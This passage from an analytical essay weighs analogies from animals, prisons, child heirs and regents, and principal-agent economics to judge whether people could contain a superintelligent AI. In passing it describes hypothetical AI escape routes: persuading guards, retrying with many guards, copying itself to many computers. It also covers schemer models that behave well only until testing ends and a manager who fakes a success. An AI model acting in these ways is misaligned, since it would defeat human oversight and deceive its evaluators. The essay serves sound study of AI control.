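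These pairs, in which the more able party isn't human, suggest that a gap in ability often has little effect on who controls whom. This may be partly because most animals have no use for control. A chimpanzee would gain nothing from controlling mice, whereas the ape argument concerns a party that has both the ability and a motive to take control.

Animals may also have good reasons not to fight to the end. John Maynard Smith and George Price showed in 1973 that animals that back down can coexist indefinitely with aggressive ones when fights do enough harm. In a related game, two drivers head straight for each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly can't swerve will beat a cleverer opponent who would rather lose than crash. Reasoning well gives little advantage in such contests and can even be a handicap. But this assumes the cleverer driver can't avoid the game, for example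 by taking another road.

Defenders of the gap hypothesis can answer that intelligence brings control only above some threshold. One participant in the discussion places the threshold at the ability to make better weapons than other animals have, and another at shelter and stored food. A threshold would explain both the leopards and the gorillas. But humans are the only living species to have crossed it, so there is no example of what happens when both parties are above it. According to the post, there might be a similar divide between people and AI, but there is no reason to be, say, 90 per cent confident of it.

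### Tools and groups

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the argument is about the wrong property. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI's effects on the world depend on power rather than intelligence. They define power as the ability to modify one's environment, and they trace human power to technology. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that human intelligence is special because people have mastered tools, including AI, and not because of human biology. A person from the Stone Age would have had much the same brain as a modern forecaster, but Narayanan and Kapoor don't think such a person could predict an election today.

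It is useful to distinguish ability from power, but ability can still cause power. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) argues that technology itself came from intelligence, and points out that AI systems use tools too. It accepts that the most powerful people are not the cleverest, but notes that they can hire the cleverest. On this view, intelligence is necessary for power but not sufficient.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that there is no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people using AI. The reply objects that this is true by definition, since every improvement in AI then counts as an improvement in people. That objection seems only partly fair. If people used trustworthy AI systems to guard a dangerous one, the relevant gap would be between the dangerous system and the combined abilities of the people and their AI guards. Gorillas had no comparable help against humans.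 But the AI guards would be no help if they were unreliable or sided with the dangerous system, so people would first have to solve much the same problem for the guards.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think that many of the limits on an AI's power lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. An AI that discovers a drug still has to wait for clinical trials. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, answers that a superintelligence could influence the people and institutions that set those limits, for example by persuading officials to relax regulations. That may well work, but an AI that needs a factory still has to get people or machines to build it.

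In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel puts more weight on cooperation than on tools. He observes that physicists don't run the world, and that heads of government have power because many people accept their authority. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died poor, but having many people like him helped Britain build an empire. Patel therefore expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else by ordinary commercial means, and thinks this is a better model than a single AI that outwits humanity.

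His example supports the same conclusion as Henrich's cases. Intelligence brought people power mainly when many of them could combine what they knew.

### Whether AI fits the restated premise

A longer version of the second premise fits this evidence best: *Humans control what happens to gorillas because human minds and hands allowed large groups to cooperate and to build up knowledge and tools over many generations, while gorillas could do neither on a comparable scale.* The third premise now has to apply to all of these causes, so it depends on whether a superintelligent AI would have some equivalent of inherited knowledge and of human groups, and whether people would lack both as much as gorillas do.

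AI systems already have much of the inherited knowledge that humans have written down, because developers train language models on far more text than anyone could read. One participant in the forum discussion doubts that this is entirely the models' own achievement. Someone given modern hardware and code in 1950 could not have done much with them, because there was no internet to train on. That is a fair point about where the ability comes from, but the ability is no less useful, just as numerals are useful to people who didn't invent them.

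*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* groups these models with earlier inventions that help people learn from one another, such as writing, print and internet search. If that is all they are, they add to human power just as libraries do. The comparison is weaker for AI agents, which supply information but also carry out tasks that a library can't, such as opening accounts and writing programs.

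AI may also be much better than people at passing knowledge on. It takes 20 or 30 years to train a human expert, who later retires and dies. A trained model doesn't age, so there is no death, in Pope's terms, to wipe out the learning. People can also copy the model in minutes, with everything it has learned. Current systems don't necessarily accumulate knowledge as a society does. A copy starts with only what its original had learned, and new discoveries have to reach the other copies through further training or shared records. But this need not take as long as raising a child.

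AIs also have a rough counterpart to human groups. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) recount Google's announcement in May 2026 that a team of its AI agents had built an entire operating system, reportedly from a single prompt. A reader of Patel's essay points out that one AI is already a collective, since it can copy itself and transfer its memories. Large groups of people needed language, trust and institutions before they could do anything similar. Copies of one model start with the same abilities and habits, which should make it easier for them to work together. But Google's agents were working on a task that people had given them, so the example doesn't show whether copies would cooperate for purposes of their own.

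So a superintelligent AI could plausibly have everything attributed to human minds in the restated premise. It would still need an equivalent of hands. At first, these would be machines that people own or people who do what it asks.

Humans facing AI are in a quite different position from gorillas facing humans. Humans can cooperate in groups of millions, and they have libraries, laboratories and armies. Vinding argues on these grounds that the comparison with chimpanzees is misleading. He calls symbolic language and cumulative technology "zero-to-one" differences, since humans have both and chimpanzees have neither. A species can go from no science to some science only once, and any later improvement, however large, is a change of degree. AI could give the world better physics and more energy, but humans already have physics and already harness energy on a large scale.

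Vinding is right that nothing could put humans in exactly the gorillas' position. But he doesn't show that differences of degree are harmless, and he says his argument is no reason for complacency. Britain and the countries it conquered all had language, laws and inherited technology. Britain's advantage in ships, weapons and industry was a difference of degree, but it was often enough for conquest.

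Speed would probably be the most important difference between people and AI. A participant in the forum discussion imagines being awake for only one day a month. He thinks that after a few of those days he would be overwhelmed by everything he had missed, even though he would still have language, science and all his old knowledge. People might be in this position if AI systems did most of the world's research at many times human speed. The AI systems' lead would be much smaller if there were only a few of them and they had to wait for people to run their experiments.

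Once the second premise is restated, the conclusion of the ape argument no longer follows as it stands. Gorillas lost control to a species that could build on its knowledge when they could not. People can build on theirs, but they would face a rival that could do so faster, and the gorillas' history contains no evidence of how much faster it would have to be to take control.

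## Cases in which one party tries to confine another

Gorillas lost their forests to humans, whom they had never tried to contain. This is *displacement*, in which one party takes land or other resources that another needs. It differs from *failed confinement*, in which one party gets past limits that another has set on it.

AI could displace people or escape their confinement. Suppose companies hand more and more farms, factories and power stations to AI systems because the systems run them better. People could gradually lose control over what they need to live, even if no system escaped. That would be displacement, and the history of gorillas is some evidence about it. If an AI got out of an isolated test environment against its developers' wishes, that would be failed confinement, and the gorillas' history contains almost no evidence about it. Someone could accept everything Russell says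 about gorillas and conclude that people should contain a superintelligent AI *before* it is free to compete with them. The comparison is a reason to want containment to work, but it doesn't help much in predicting whether it will.

That requires cases in which one party tried to confine another. The table sorts cases by whether anyone tried to confine the other party, and by how capable the party to be controlled was compared with the one that would control it.

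| Party to be controlled | Confinement attempted | No confinement attempted |
|---|---|---|
| **Less able** | Zoo animals, pets, pests behind fences, germs under quarantine | Emus that soldiers tried to shoot |
| **About equally able** | Prisoners | Countries that others conquered |
| **More able** | Almost no cases; a contained superintelligent AI would belong here | Humans living alongside gorillas; animals whose parasites alter their behaviour |

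### Zoo animals

Zoos are fairly good at keeping animals in. The Christian Science Monitor's *Ollie the bobcat is safely returned* reports that the American zoo association estimates about five escapes a year across its 213 facilities, or one per facility every 43 years. The association has an interest in reporting a low number and may not count minor incidents, but even several times as many escapes would be few for so many animals.

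An animal that leaves its enclosure usually doesn't get far. DW's *Uncaged! When animals escape their zoos* describes a gorilla in London that reached only a staff area and an orangutan in Duisburg that was shot at the zoo's perimeter. Both apes got past a barrier but remained under human control, because people also controlled everything beyond it.

Birds escape more often than cleverer animals because they need only an open door and the ability to fly. According to BBC Science Focus' *The greatest zoo escapes in history*, birds made up almost half of the vertebrate escapes in Australian zoo records from 1870 to 2010, and zoos recovered them less often than other escaped animals. A flamingo that flew out of a Kansas zoo in 2005 was still free in 2023. In *Leaky doors*, Vall-llosera and Cassey (2017) collected reports of more than 5,000 pet birds that went missing in Australia over 15 years.

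Escapes from American zoos often involve primates. Their intelligence may be part of the reason, but having hands may also help them, and keepers are sometimes careless. Discover's *These 8 Zoo Escapes Got Pretty Wild* recounts how more than a hundred macaques escaped from an enclosure near New York in 1935 because of one keeper's oversight.

### Prisons

Prisoners are roughly as intelligent as the people who guard them, so a difference in intelligence can't explain why most of them don't escape. *SPACE I* (Aebi and Cocco, 2026), which compiles figures from European prison services for the Council of Europe, reports a median rate of 2.4 escapes per 10,000 inmates in 2024. Czechia, Hungary and the Netherlands together held about 49,000 people and reported no escapes.

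At the other extreme, Switzerland reported 569 per 10,000, though it attributed only 21 of its 398 escapes to closed prisons. Aebi and Cocco warn that comparisons between countries are always problematic because prison services collect data differently. The figures for a single country are easier to interpret.

HMPPS (2026), the prison and probation service for England and Wales, recorded 14 escapes in the year to March 2026. That is 1.6 per 10,000 prisoners, based on the prison population of 87,342 given in the Ministry of Justice's *Offender management statistics quarterly* (2026). All 14 prisoners escaped from escorts, who take prisoners to places such as courts and hospitals, and nobody broke out of a closed prison. Ten were no longer at large 30 days later.

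In the same year, prisons and escort services released 192 people by mistake, for reasons such as miscalculated sentences. That is almost 14 times the number of escapes, and it excludes errors the prisoner deliberately helped to cause. So confinement often fails without any effort by the captive. An AI's keepers could make similar mistakes, such as giving it the wrong permissions, and even an AI with very limited abilities could get out that way.

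Prisons show that a party can confine another without being more intelligent, if it has enough other advantages. Prison services build the walls in advance, employ about one member of staff for every 1.4 inmates in the median European country, and can call the police when someone escapes. Prisons aren't a counterexample to the gap hypothesis, though, because it concerns large gaps in intelligence, and there is no large gap between staff and inmates.

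The low escape rates also make walls look more effective than they are, because many prisoners have good reasons to stay. Open prisons have no physical barrier, yet only 78 people absconded from them in England and Wales that year. Prisons there also granted temporary release 404,005 times, and the prisoner failed to return only 51 times. Most prisoners expect to leave legally one day and would lose a lot by running away. An AI might have no comparable reason to stay, and containment has to work whatever the AI's goals are. The useful figure would be the escape rate among prisoners determined to get out, which these statistics don't record.

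### Would a more able captive escape more often?

Pessimists can make the following argument from escapes:

1. Captives sometimes escape from keepers who are more able than they are.
2. Greater ability makes a captive more likely to escape.
3. A captive that was more able than its keepers would therefore escape more often.

This is an *a fortiori* argument, meaning that if something is true in a less favourable case, it should be all the more true in a more favourable one. It is a better argument about containment than the comparison with wild gorillas, because somebody has tried to confine the captive. But it works only if the second premise is true and the keeper's other advantages stay the same.

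Birds escape from zoos more often than apes, but this doesn't refute the second premise, because zoos keep birds and apes in different enclosures. If keepers build the most secure enclosures for the cleverest animals, clever animals might escape no more often than stupid ones even though cleverness helps a great deal. Prison records have the same problem. In England and Wales, only two Category A prisoners, those whose escape would be most dangerous, have escaped in the last 29 years. They are held under the tightest security, so this doesn't show that they are bad at escaping. To measure the effect of ability, one would have to put captives of different ability behind the same barrier.

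The premise is still plausible without such an experiment. A captive that understands a lock better than its designer did has a better chance of opening it, and one that understands its guards has a better chance of deceiving them. Ability helps less when there is no lock or guard within reach, so a brilliant prisoner alone in a concrete cell is about as stuck as anyone else. But a useful AI can't be that isolated, because people have to read its answers and act on at least some of them.

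The other condition is harder to meet. A zoo keeper's biggest advantage is that she understands the ape much better than it understands her, and a superintelligent AI would presumably reverse this. But people can pause software, copy it and see how the copy behaves in a hundred different environments, which no zoo can do with a gorilla. The animal cases don't show which of these differences would matter more.

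Even if the argument succeeds, escapes that happen "more often" could still be rare. Suppose, for illustration, that a superintelligent AI were ten times as likely to escape in a given year as the median European prisoner. Its risk of escape would be 0.24 per cent a year, or about 7 per cent over 30 years. If it were a hundred times as likely to escape, the 30-year risk would be 52 per cent. Ten separate systems, each with a 7 per cent risk, would together have a 51 per cent chance of at least one escape. The argument doesn't establish whether the factor is closer to ten or a hundred, or rule out a thousand.

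Prisoners and AI probably differ more in the consequences of an escape than in the rate of escape. The police look for one person, who has to eat and sleep somewhere, whereas an AI that got out might copy itself to many computers, and its keepers would have to find every copy.

### The cat and the carrier

Optimists have their own animal stories, in which a less intelligent party gets the better of a more intelligent one. Idle Words' *Superintelligence*, a 2016 talk by the web developer Maciej Cegłowski, contains three of the best known. In the first, Stephen Hawking, who was almost completely paralysed, wants his cat to get into its carrier. However much he studies feline psychology, the cat won't go in if it doesn't want to. Cegłowski thinks an AI on a server would be in much the same position, since it could only talk to people. In the second, Hawking is replaced by Einstein, who was physically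 able to grab the cat. But he would be using strength rather than intelligence, and the cat might put up a good fight.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI, replied in *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017). On the first story, MIRI argues that an AI could hire someone to put the cat in the carrier, since an internet connection is enough to trade shares, send emails and employ people. On the second, it argues that Einstein could train the cat with rewards if he had time. It adds that people are easier to influence than cats, because they act on abstract ideas and chains of reasoning and can be bribed or blackmailed.

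The point about hiring is a good reply to Cegłowski's general claim that an AI without a body would be weak. It is less relevant to containment, because people trying to contain an AI would make its internet connection one of the first things they removed. The point about persuasion matters more, since even an isolated AI has someone to talk to.

In Cegłowski's stories, the AI is in Hawking's place and people are in the cat's. Getting the cat into the carrier would correspond to getting a guard to open the door. The guard only has to refuse, and cats show that refusing can take very little intelligence. But a cat has to resist only one owner, whereas an AI might be able to try many guards, or the same guard many times. If each attempt had an independent 1 per cent chance of success, there would be a 95 per cent chance that at least one of 300 succeeded. Unlike cats, though, guards can report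 an attempt. If people shut the system down after the first report, it may never get to make a second attempt.

Cegłowski also doubts that an AI could predict people well if it were far more intelligent than them, because humans can't really think like cats. If he is right, that would help the guards. But people have only observed cats from outside, while developers train language models on an enormous amount of what humans have written about their own thoughts. A lack of information about people is therefore unlikely to stop such an AI from predicting them.

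A cat that wins this contest has resisted one attempt at control, but its owner still decides what it eats, whether it may go outside and whether it will have kittens.

### The Emu War

Cegłowski's third story involves groups as well as individuals. In 1932 about 20,000 emus were eating farmers' wheat in Western Australia, and the government sent soldiers with machine guns. The birds scattered whenever the shooting started. Scientific American's *The Great Emu War* describes an ambush of about 1,000 emus in which the gun jammed after the soldiers had killed perhaps a dozen. In the first week they fired 2,500 rounds to kill 200 birds. In a second campaign the soldiers did somewhat better but still used about ten bullets per emu, and the government called it off in December.

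Cegłowski is joking when he says that the emus won and that Australia has never recovered. The group sent to kill the birds was small, had two machine guns, and left after about five weeks. The government later gave local people ammunition, and they killed 57,034 emus in six months of 1934. Farmers also put up fences, which became a popular way to keep the birds off their land. The story is therefore fairly good evidence that a more able party can lose when it makes a brief, half-hearted effort with the wrong tools, but it is poor evidence about what happens when that party keeps trying.

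MIRI argues that repeated encounters favour the more intelligent and adaptable side. People once fought rats with clubs and cats, and now use traps, poison and birth control. Mosquitoes have survived every human campaign against them, but geneticists can now alter males to father only sons, which could eventually wipe out a species.

This is a good answer to anyone who treats one lost battle as the final result. But between the club and the rat poison, people gained knowledge without individually becoming noticeably cleverer, so the examples support the gap hypothesis no better than they support the view that accumulated knowledge brings control. People trying to contain an AI could also learn from repeated encounters, if they noticed and survived their failures, but the side that learned faster from each round would have the advantage.

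### Resisting control and exercising it

The emus resisted human control in 1932 without gaining any control over people. Most of them survived, and they ate some of the wheat, but people decided everything else about the relationship, including whether the law protected emus. The authorities had reclassified them from a protected species to vermin in 1922, and they are protected again today.

Containment requires people to control a more able party. If people could only do as well against a superintelligent AI as the emus did against the army, they might survive and cause it a good deal of trouble, but they wouldn't be containing it. Stories about stubborn animals therefore don't support optimism about containment, but they are relevant to the separate and important question of whether humans would die out or be completely powerless after losing control.

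Germs are a more serious difficulty for the gap hypothesis. The gap between people and a virus is extremely wide, and people have eradicated smallpox. But they can't control what influenza does next winter, despite a century of research and strong reasons to try. A defender could limit the hypothesis to parties that can have aims, which seems reasonable, since nobody was thinking of viruses when they proposed it. Without that restriction, germs are a counterexample to any version that allows no exceptions.

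Germs offer little comfort to optimists about containing AI, though. They are hard to control because they are numerous, hard to see and quick to multiply, and because they change faster than people can develop drugs. Humans have none of these advantages over software. An AI that could copy itself to many computers would have most of them, so it is closer to the germ in this comparison, but it could also plan.

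Some parasites go further and control a more able host. One group of fungi infects ants and, despite having no brain, makes them climb a plant and bite into it before they die, which puts the fungus in a good place to spread its spores. The single-celled parasite *Toxoplasma*, which can complete its life cycle only inside a cat, makes rats less afraid of cats.

These cases show that a less able party can sometimes control a more able one, and what such control can depend on. The parasite works from inside its host's body, where the host can't easily detect or remove it, and it changes only a few behaviours. Its methods also evolved through natural selection over a vast number of infections, most of which could fail without stopping the process. People have access to the inside of an AI, since they train it and can alter it, but they may not get a vast number of attempts with a superintelligent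 one.

### The nearly empty box

The table contains almost no cases of a weaker keeper confining a stronger captive. A pessimist may take this as evidence that such confinement doesn't work. Hinton's remark that nature has few examples of the less intelligent party being in control suggests a similar inference.

The lack of cases in which a less intelligent party confined a more intelligent one is weak evidence that such confinement fails, because hardly anyone has tried it. The evidence would be stronger if there had been many attempts and they had failed. Building a cage takes planning, and humans are almost the only animals that do it. Gorillas couldn't have built one for humans, and humans have never met anything more intelligent than themselves to confine. We would therefore expect to find no cases whether such confinement usually worked or usually failed. In Bayesian terms, the likelihood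 ratio is close to 1, so the lack of cases should hardly change anyone's forecast.

Cases in which a less able party tries to confine a more able one don't give optimists much support either. Optimists sometimes point out that people have managed to confine tigers, murderers and smallpox samples, but none of these was more able than its keepers. Nobody has a record of success at confining something more able than themselves, as containing a superintelligent AI would require, so anyone confident that it would work needs some other basis for that confidence.

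A few cases come close to a less intelligent party confining a much more intelligent one. Some prisoners, for example, are cleverer than all of their guards. The Roman Inquisition kept Galileo under house arrest for the last eight years of his life, and he was presumably a better reasoner than most of the people enforcing the sentence. Institutions can therefore hold individuals who are more able than the people who run them. But the gap in intelligence between Galileo and an ordinary official was tiny compared with the gap between either of them and a gorilla. He was also one old man, in poor health and eventually blind, held by a Church with officials all over Italy.

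Child rulers and mothers who obey their babies' cries are better-known examples of a less able party in charge, with a much wider gap in ability, but these children don't confine the adults who obey them. Experiments in which weaker AI systems guard stronger ones come closer to supplying the missing case of a less able party confining a more able one, because researchers can choose the size of the gap and count failures as well as successes.

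## Children in charge of adults

In the comparisons with children, the child is the weaker party but is formally in charge at first, as people are with AI. The child also chooses who will work for them, but can't tell whether the work is any good. These similarities make the comparisons with children closer to AI containment than the comparison with apes. They also suggest a less noticeable kind of failure, in which the child is still the owner in name but someone else makes the decisions.

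Hinton has used several versions of this comparison. Fox Business' *'Godfather of AI' warns machines could soon outthink humans* reports that, at the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he asked his audience to imagine being in charge of a playground of three-year-olds while also working for them. The adult stands for the AI. The children can give orders, but the adult can get their way by offering sweets, a detail mentioned in a sceptical TechCentral.ie column (2026).

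The five-year-old in his Toronto version, who has to supervise a tough adult, might refuse every bribe and still fail, because she can't follow what the adult is doing or make him stop. The three-year-olds who take the sweets, by contrast, give up control willingly, because the adult understands what they want and they don't understand what they are giving away. A rule against accepting gifts would protect them, but it wouldn't help the five-year-old.

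In *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover* (Zhao, 2025), Hinton uses the point about persuasion to argue against off switches. He reasons that somebody has to be in charge of the switch, and a much more intelligent AI only needs to talk to that person. It could say, for instance, that without it the electricity would fail and people would starve. But the AI might be telling the truth. If people had let it run the power grid, the person in charge of the switch would have a good reason not to press it, even if the AI was unpersuasive. This problem comes from dependence on the AI, and people could reduce it beforehand by keeping another way to run the grid.

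### The eight-year-old heir

Cotra gave the most detailed version in 2021. An eight-year-old inherits a company worth $1 trillion and has no adult she can trust. She must hire someone to run the company, invest her money and make a parent's decisions, such as which school she goes to. She can't see CVs or ask for references, so she has to rely on an interview or work trial that she designs herself. She is very rich, so plenty of people apply, and they include three types:

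- **Saints** want to look after her long-term interests.
- **Sycophants** do whatever pleases her now or fits the letter of her instructions, regardless of what happens later.
- **Schemers** want the company's wealth and power for purposes of their own.

Cotra goes through three tests that the child might think of.

| Test | How a Sycophant passes | How a Schemer passes |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates explain their plans | Offers a bad plan that sounds good to a child, and means to follow it | Says whatever will get the job |
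| Candidates try to decide as the child would | Really does decide like an eight-year-old, which would ruin the company | Imitates her until she hires him |
| Each candidate runs things for a trial period | Makes her happy in the short term | Behaves well until the trial is over |

The child stands for the people who train an AI. Hiring stands for training, which searches through a huge range of possible models and keeps one that performs well. Like the child, the trainers judge candidates mainly by how they behave. Cotra says the analogy isn't perfect and is only meant to convey some intuitions.

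For the third test, Cotra asks readers to assume that the candidates can't take over during the trial, so containment works for as long as the trial lasts. The child loses the company only after she ends the trial and gives the winner full control. The story is therefore mainly about alignment, and about whether tests can reveal what an agent wants. A child who kept her manager on trial for ever would avoid this particular disaster, but she would have to keep approving decisions she didn't understand. To learn about containment, one would have to drop Cotra's assumption and ask whether an eight-year-old could stop an ambitious adult from taking over during the trial.

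The chance of a bad choice also depends on who applies. Suppose, for illustration, that 60 per cent of the applicants are Saints. Because their honest plans sound dull, only 30 per cent of Saints pass the child's test, compared with 90 per cent of everyone else. A person who passes has a one in three chance of being a Saint. If 99 per cent of the applicants were Saints, a person who passed the same bad test would have a 97 per cent chance of being one.

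Cotra doesn't give proportions, because people disagree about the equivalent proportions for AI. Optimists tend to think training will most easily produce a model that does roughly what people intended, while pessimists think it will more easily produce a Schemer. She warns against assuming that training will settle on whatever seems natural to a person. For example, if every example of an unfamiliar object is red and has the same shape, people expect the shape to define it, but researchers have found that neural networks usually go by the colour.

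Some optimists reject the story altogether because they doubt that AI models will have long-term goals and think that calling them Saints or Schemers makes them sound too human. Others hope that some models could report on the rest, or that people will get enough practice on weaker systems. Pessimists answer that Schemers would gain more by cooperating with one another than by reporting on one another. They add that there may be only a couple of years between the first real Schemers and models powerful enough to decide humanity's future.

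People can take the story seriously without drawing an extreme conclusion. Holden Karnofsky, who published it on his blog, uses it in *High-level hopes for AI alignment* to explain why an AI might deceive the people testing it. In the same piece, he disagrees with those who think humanity is doomed if very powerful AI arrives soon.

### From the child to the AI

Hinton's and Cotra's versions share an argument that goes roughly like this:

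1. A child who employs adults can't reliably tell good work from bad, or a loyal adult from one who is pretending.
2. An employer who can't tell these things doesn't control what her employees do, whatever her formal authority.
3. People who employed a superintelligent AI would be just as unable to judge its work and its loyalty.
4. Therefore, they would not control it.

Hardly anyone would dispute the first premise, but the second is too strong. Most patients can't judge a surgeon's technique, but a surgeon will still call off an operation if the patient withdraws consent. Hospitals, courts and other surgeons all support the patient, and some of them can judge the work. People can have effective authority over something they don't understand if somebody who does understand it supports them. Cotra's child has no such helper, so the second premise is much more plausible in that case. But the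 third premise must then be that people couldn't judge the AI and would also have no trustworthy helper who could.

People can also check some work they couldn't have done themselves. A simple program can confirm each step of a proof that no mathematician would have found, and an eight-year-old can see whether money is still in a drawer. For containment, people mostly need to know whether the AI has stayed within its limits, which may be easier to check than whether a five-year plan it proposes is wise. Checking is harder when the AI's job is to write software or design drugs, because the output is meant to leave the enclosure and somebody has to work out what it will do.

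### The mother and her baby

Hinton has offered a more hopeful comparison since 2025. Rogelberg (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models with ‘maternal*, reports that he called a mother and her baby "the only model we have" of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one. His reasoning has five steps:

1. An AI that pursues goals will want to stay in existence and gain more control, because both help it to achieve almost anything else.
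2. If it is much more intelligent than people and wants to take over, it will be able to.
3. People therefore need an AI that doesn't want to.
4. Mothers are much more intelligent than babies, but babies get what they need because evolution made mothers care about them.
5. People should therefore try to build AI that cares about them in a similar way.

Such an AI might be able to rewrite its own code, but Hinton thinks it wouldn't remove its concern for people, just as most mothers would refuse to have their maternal instincts switched off because they know the baby would suffer. If one AI mother turned against humans, he expects only the other AI mothers could restrain her. He told Zhao that he had held this view for only a few months and that nobody really knows what will happen.

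He was still defending it in 2026. Egan's *Godfather of AI* (2026) reports that in August he ruled out keeping control by "just outthinking them so they can't escape", but said people might manage to make AI care about them because "we're still in control". In November he told an American television interviewer that AI much more intelligent than people will find a way out of any human controls. He also complained that companies train their models to be very clever and obsessed with reward, which is nothing like motherhood. 观察者网's *中国对AI的理解，比美国政府要深入得多* (2026) gives the interview in Chinese translation.

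Hinton's second step is close to the gap hypothesis with a motive added, and the mother and baby provide no evidence for it. He openly assumes that containment will fail and offers them as a model for living with the result. TechCentral.ie quotes him as saying that you can fire an assistant, but "you can't fire your mother".

It is also doubtful that the baby controls its mother. A baby's cry gets it fed, but its mother decides where it lives, what it eats and who may hold it. The cry works only because she cares, and a baby has no way to restrain a mother who doesn't, so this isn't a case of containment. It isn't a counterexample to the gap hypothesis either, since the baby never had control to lose. It does show that a completely dependent party can do well if the stronger one wants it to.

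智能枢纽's *图灵奖和诺奖双料得主辛顿绝望改口* (2026), an unsigned Chinese commentary, raises several objections to Hinton's proposal, including that caring isn't the same as obeying. A mother who thinks motorcycles are dangerous may forbid her child to ride one, and an AI that cared about people might decide to keep all of them somewhere safe. This is true, but it is a weaker objection than it seems, because Hinton has already accepted that people would no longer be in charge. It is still a reason to want something better than his proposal, if something better is possible.

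The commentary's main objection comes from evolutionary biology. *Hamilton's rule* gives the condition under which natural selection favours helping a relative at some cost to oneself:

r × B > C

Here r is how closely the two are related, B is the reproductive success the recipient gains, and C is the reproductive success the helper loses. A mother and child have an r of one half, so selection can favour a sacrifice in which she loses 4 units and the child gains 10, because half of 10 is more than 4. An AI isn't related to anyone, so r is zero and no benefit is large enough for selection to favour a sacrifice.

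This explains why nobody should expect AI to care about people by default. It doesn't show that AI can't care, because the rule describes what natural selection favours, whereas companies choose how to train AI. Even in humans, the care that evolution produced extends beyond relatives, for example to adopted children.

The commentary also points out that a mother's care depends on hormones and on how unbearable she finds her baby's crying, and that computer chips have neither. A different mechanism could perhaps produce the same care, but nobody has yet shown one as dependable. Even with these mechanisms, some mothers neglect their babies and a few kill them. Humanity can survive that because each mother has only her own children. If everyone depended on one AI, a 1 per cent failure rate among such AIs would mean a 1 per cent chance of disaster for everyone at once.

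Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who appeared on a panel with Hinton in August 2026, objects to an earlier step in his argument. Egan reports that she criticized both "doomerism" and utopian talk, and described AI as a powerful tool that does harm if people use it wrongly. If AI remains a tool in that sense, Hinton's first step is false and AI doesn't need maternal instincts. Her description fits AI agents less well than it fits earlier software, because agents choose many of their own intermediate steps.

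### Child monarchs and their regents

Children have inherited kingdoms while adults called regents governed for them, and some regents took the throne for themselves. In AD 6 the Chinese official Wang Mang began to rule on behalf of a one-year-old heir, and three years later he declared himself emperor. Edward V of England was 12 when he became king in April 1483. His uncle Richard, who was supposed to protect him, took the throne in June, and nobody saw the boy or his younger brother after that summer.

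Other regents kept the power safe for the child or gave it back. Henry III of England was nine when he became king in 1216, with rebels and a French prince holding much of the country. William Marshal, an elderly knight, governed for him and defeated the invasion. Henry reigned until 1272. Wilhelmina of the Netherlands was ten when her father died in 1890. Her mother, Emma, ruled as regent and stepped down on Wilhelmina's eighteenth birthday.

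Many outcomes fall in between. In 919 the admiral Romanos Lekapenos took over the government of the teenage Byzantine emperor Constantine VII. He married his daughter to the boy and made himself emperor too. Constantine kept his title but had little power until 945, when he was nearly 40. Louis XIV of France came to the throne at four, and Cardinal Mazarin became the dominant minister under the boy's mother, the regent. Mazarin kept running the government for ten years after Louis officially came of age. He defended the crown through a civil war and died with one of the largest private fortunes in France.

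These cases are not a representative sample, because historians remember the dramatic ones. Estimating how often regents usurp the throne would require checking every child who inherited one in some region and period, and deciding in advance how to count cases like Constantine's.

Even without a rate, the cases help to test the second premise. Henry and Wilhelmina both kept their thrones, so formal authority can survive a very wide gap in ability. But neither kept the throne by controlling the regent. In every case adults governed while the child was small, as the gap hypothesis predicts. The cases differed in whether adults other than the regent had the power and the motive to protect the child's claim. Marshal had the support of barons and churchmen who wanted Henry as king. Before Richard took the throne, he arrested the uncle who had looked after Edward and executed Lord Hastings, one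 of the boy's most powerful supporters. Wang Mang had spent years giving offices to his own followers.

The usurpations don't show that intelligence was decisive either. Richard had soldiers and a claim to the throne, and an adult of ordinary ability with the same advantages could have pushed a 12-year-old aside. Guards have also killed adult rulers who were at no disadvantage in ability. Officers of the Roman emperor Caligula's guard killed him, and two of Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi's bodyguards killed her in 1984.

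### Owners and managers

Adults who employ people better informed than themselves are far more common. Economists call whoever delegates a task the *principal* and whoever carries it out the *agent*. Shareholders are principals who usually know much less about their company than its managers do. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares the difficulty of giving an AI the right goals to that of writing a contract, which rarely covers everything that might happen. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) applies the theory to AI agents that secretly pursue their own goals, and argues that economists had already defined much of what AI researchers call "scheming".

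The economist Robin Hanson thinks that economists' research on delegation is reassuring about AI. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, he responds to a scenario of Paul Christiano's in which AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure and gradually take influence away from people. Hanson writes that economists have found delegation harder when people can't see what their agents know and do, when luck has a large effect on results, when an agent is hard to replace, and when agents can easily coordinate. He doesn't list the agent's intelligence. In most models, agents reason perfectly, and the losses from delegation are still modest. He then imagines a rich 12-year-old, "perhaps a king or queen", who needs people to manage a fortune or a kingdom. He suspects that the child would do better with more capable agents to choose from.

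A small example with invented numbers shows why that can be true. A project earns its owner 100 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. It succeeds with probability 0.8 if the manager works hard and 0.4 if he doesn't, and hard work costs him the equivalent of 10. The owner can't see how hard he works and can't fine him, so she offers a bonus, b, for success. He will work hard only if

0.8b − 10 ≥ 0.4b

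so the bonus has to be at least 25. On average she pays him 20. Half of that makes up for his effort, and the other 10 is *agency rent*, the extra that he earns because she can't watch him. She keeps 60, which is better than the 40 she would get from an idle manager with no bonus.

Now she hires a more capable manager, who succeeds with probability 0.9 when he works hard. The necessary bonus falls to 20, the rent falls to 8, and she keeps 72. She gains from his ability even though he reasons perfectly about his own interests.

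But suppose this manager can also fake a success, at a cost to himself of 1. Faking earns him 19, while hard work earns him an average of 8, so he will fake it. She will pay 20 for nothing and suffer whatever damage the fraud does. If she had known about the trick, she could have designed the contract differently. The model can't predict whether a manager will discover such a trick or how much harm it will do, because an economist has to supply both as assumptions.

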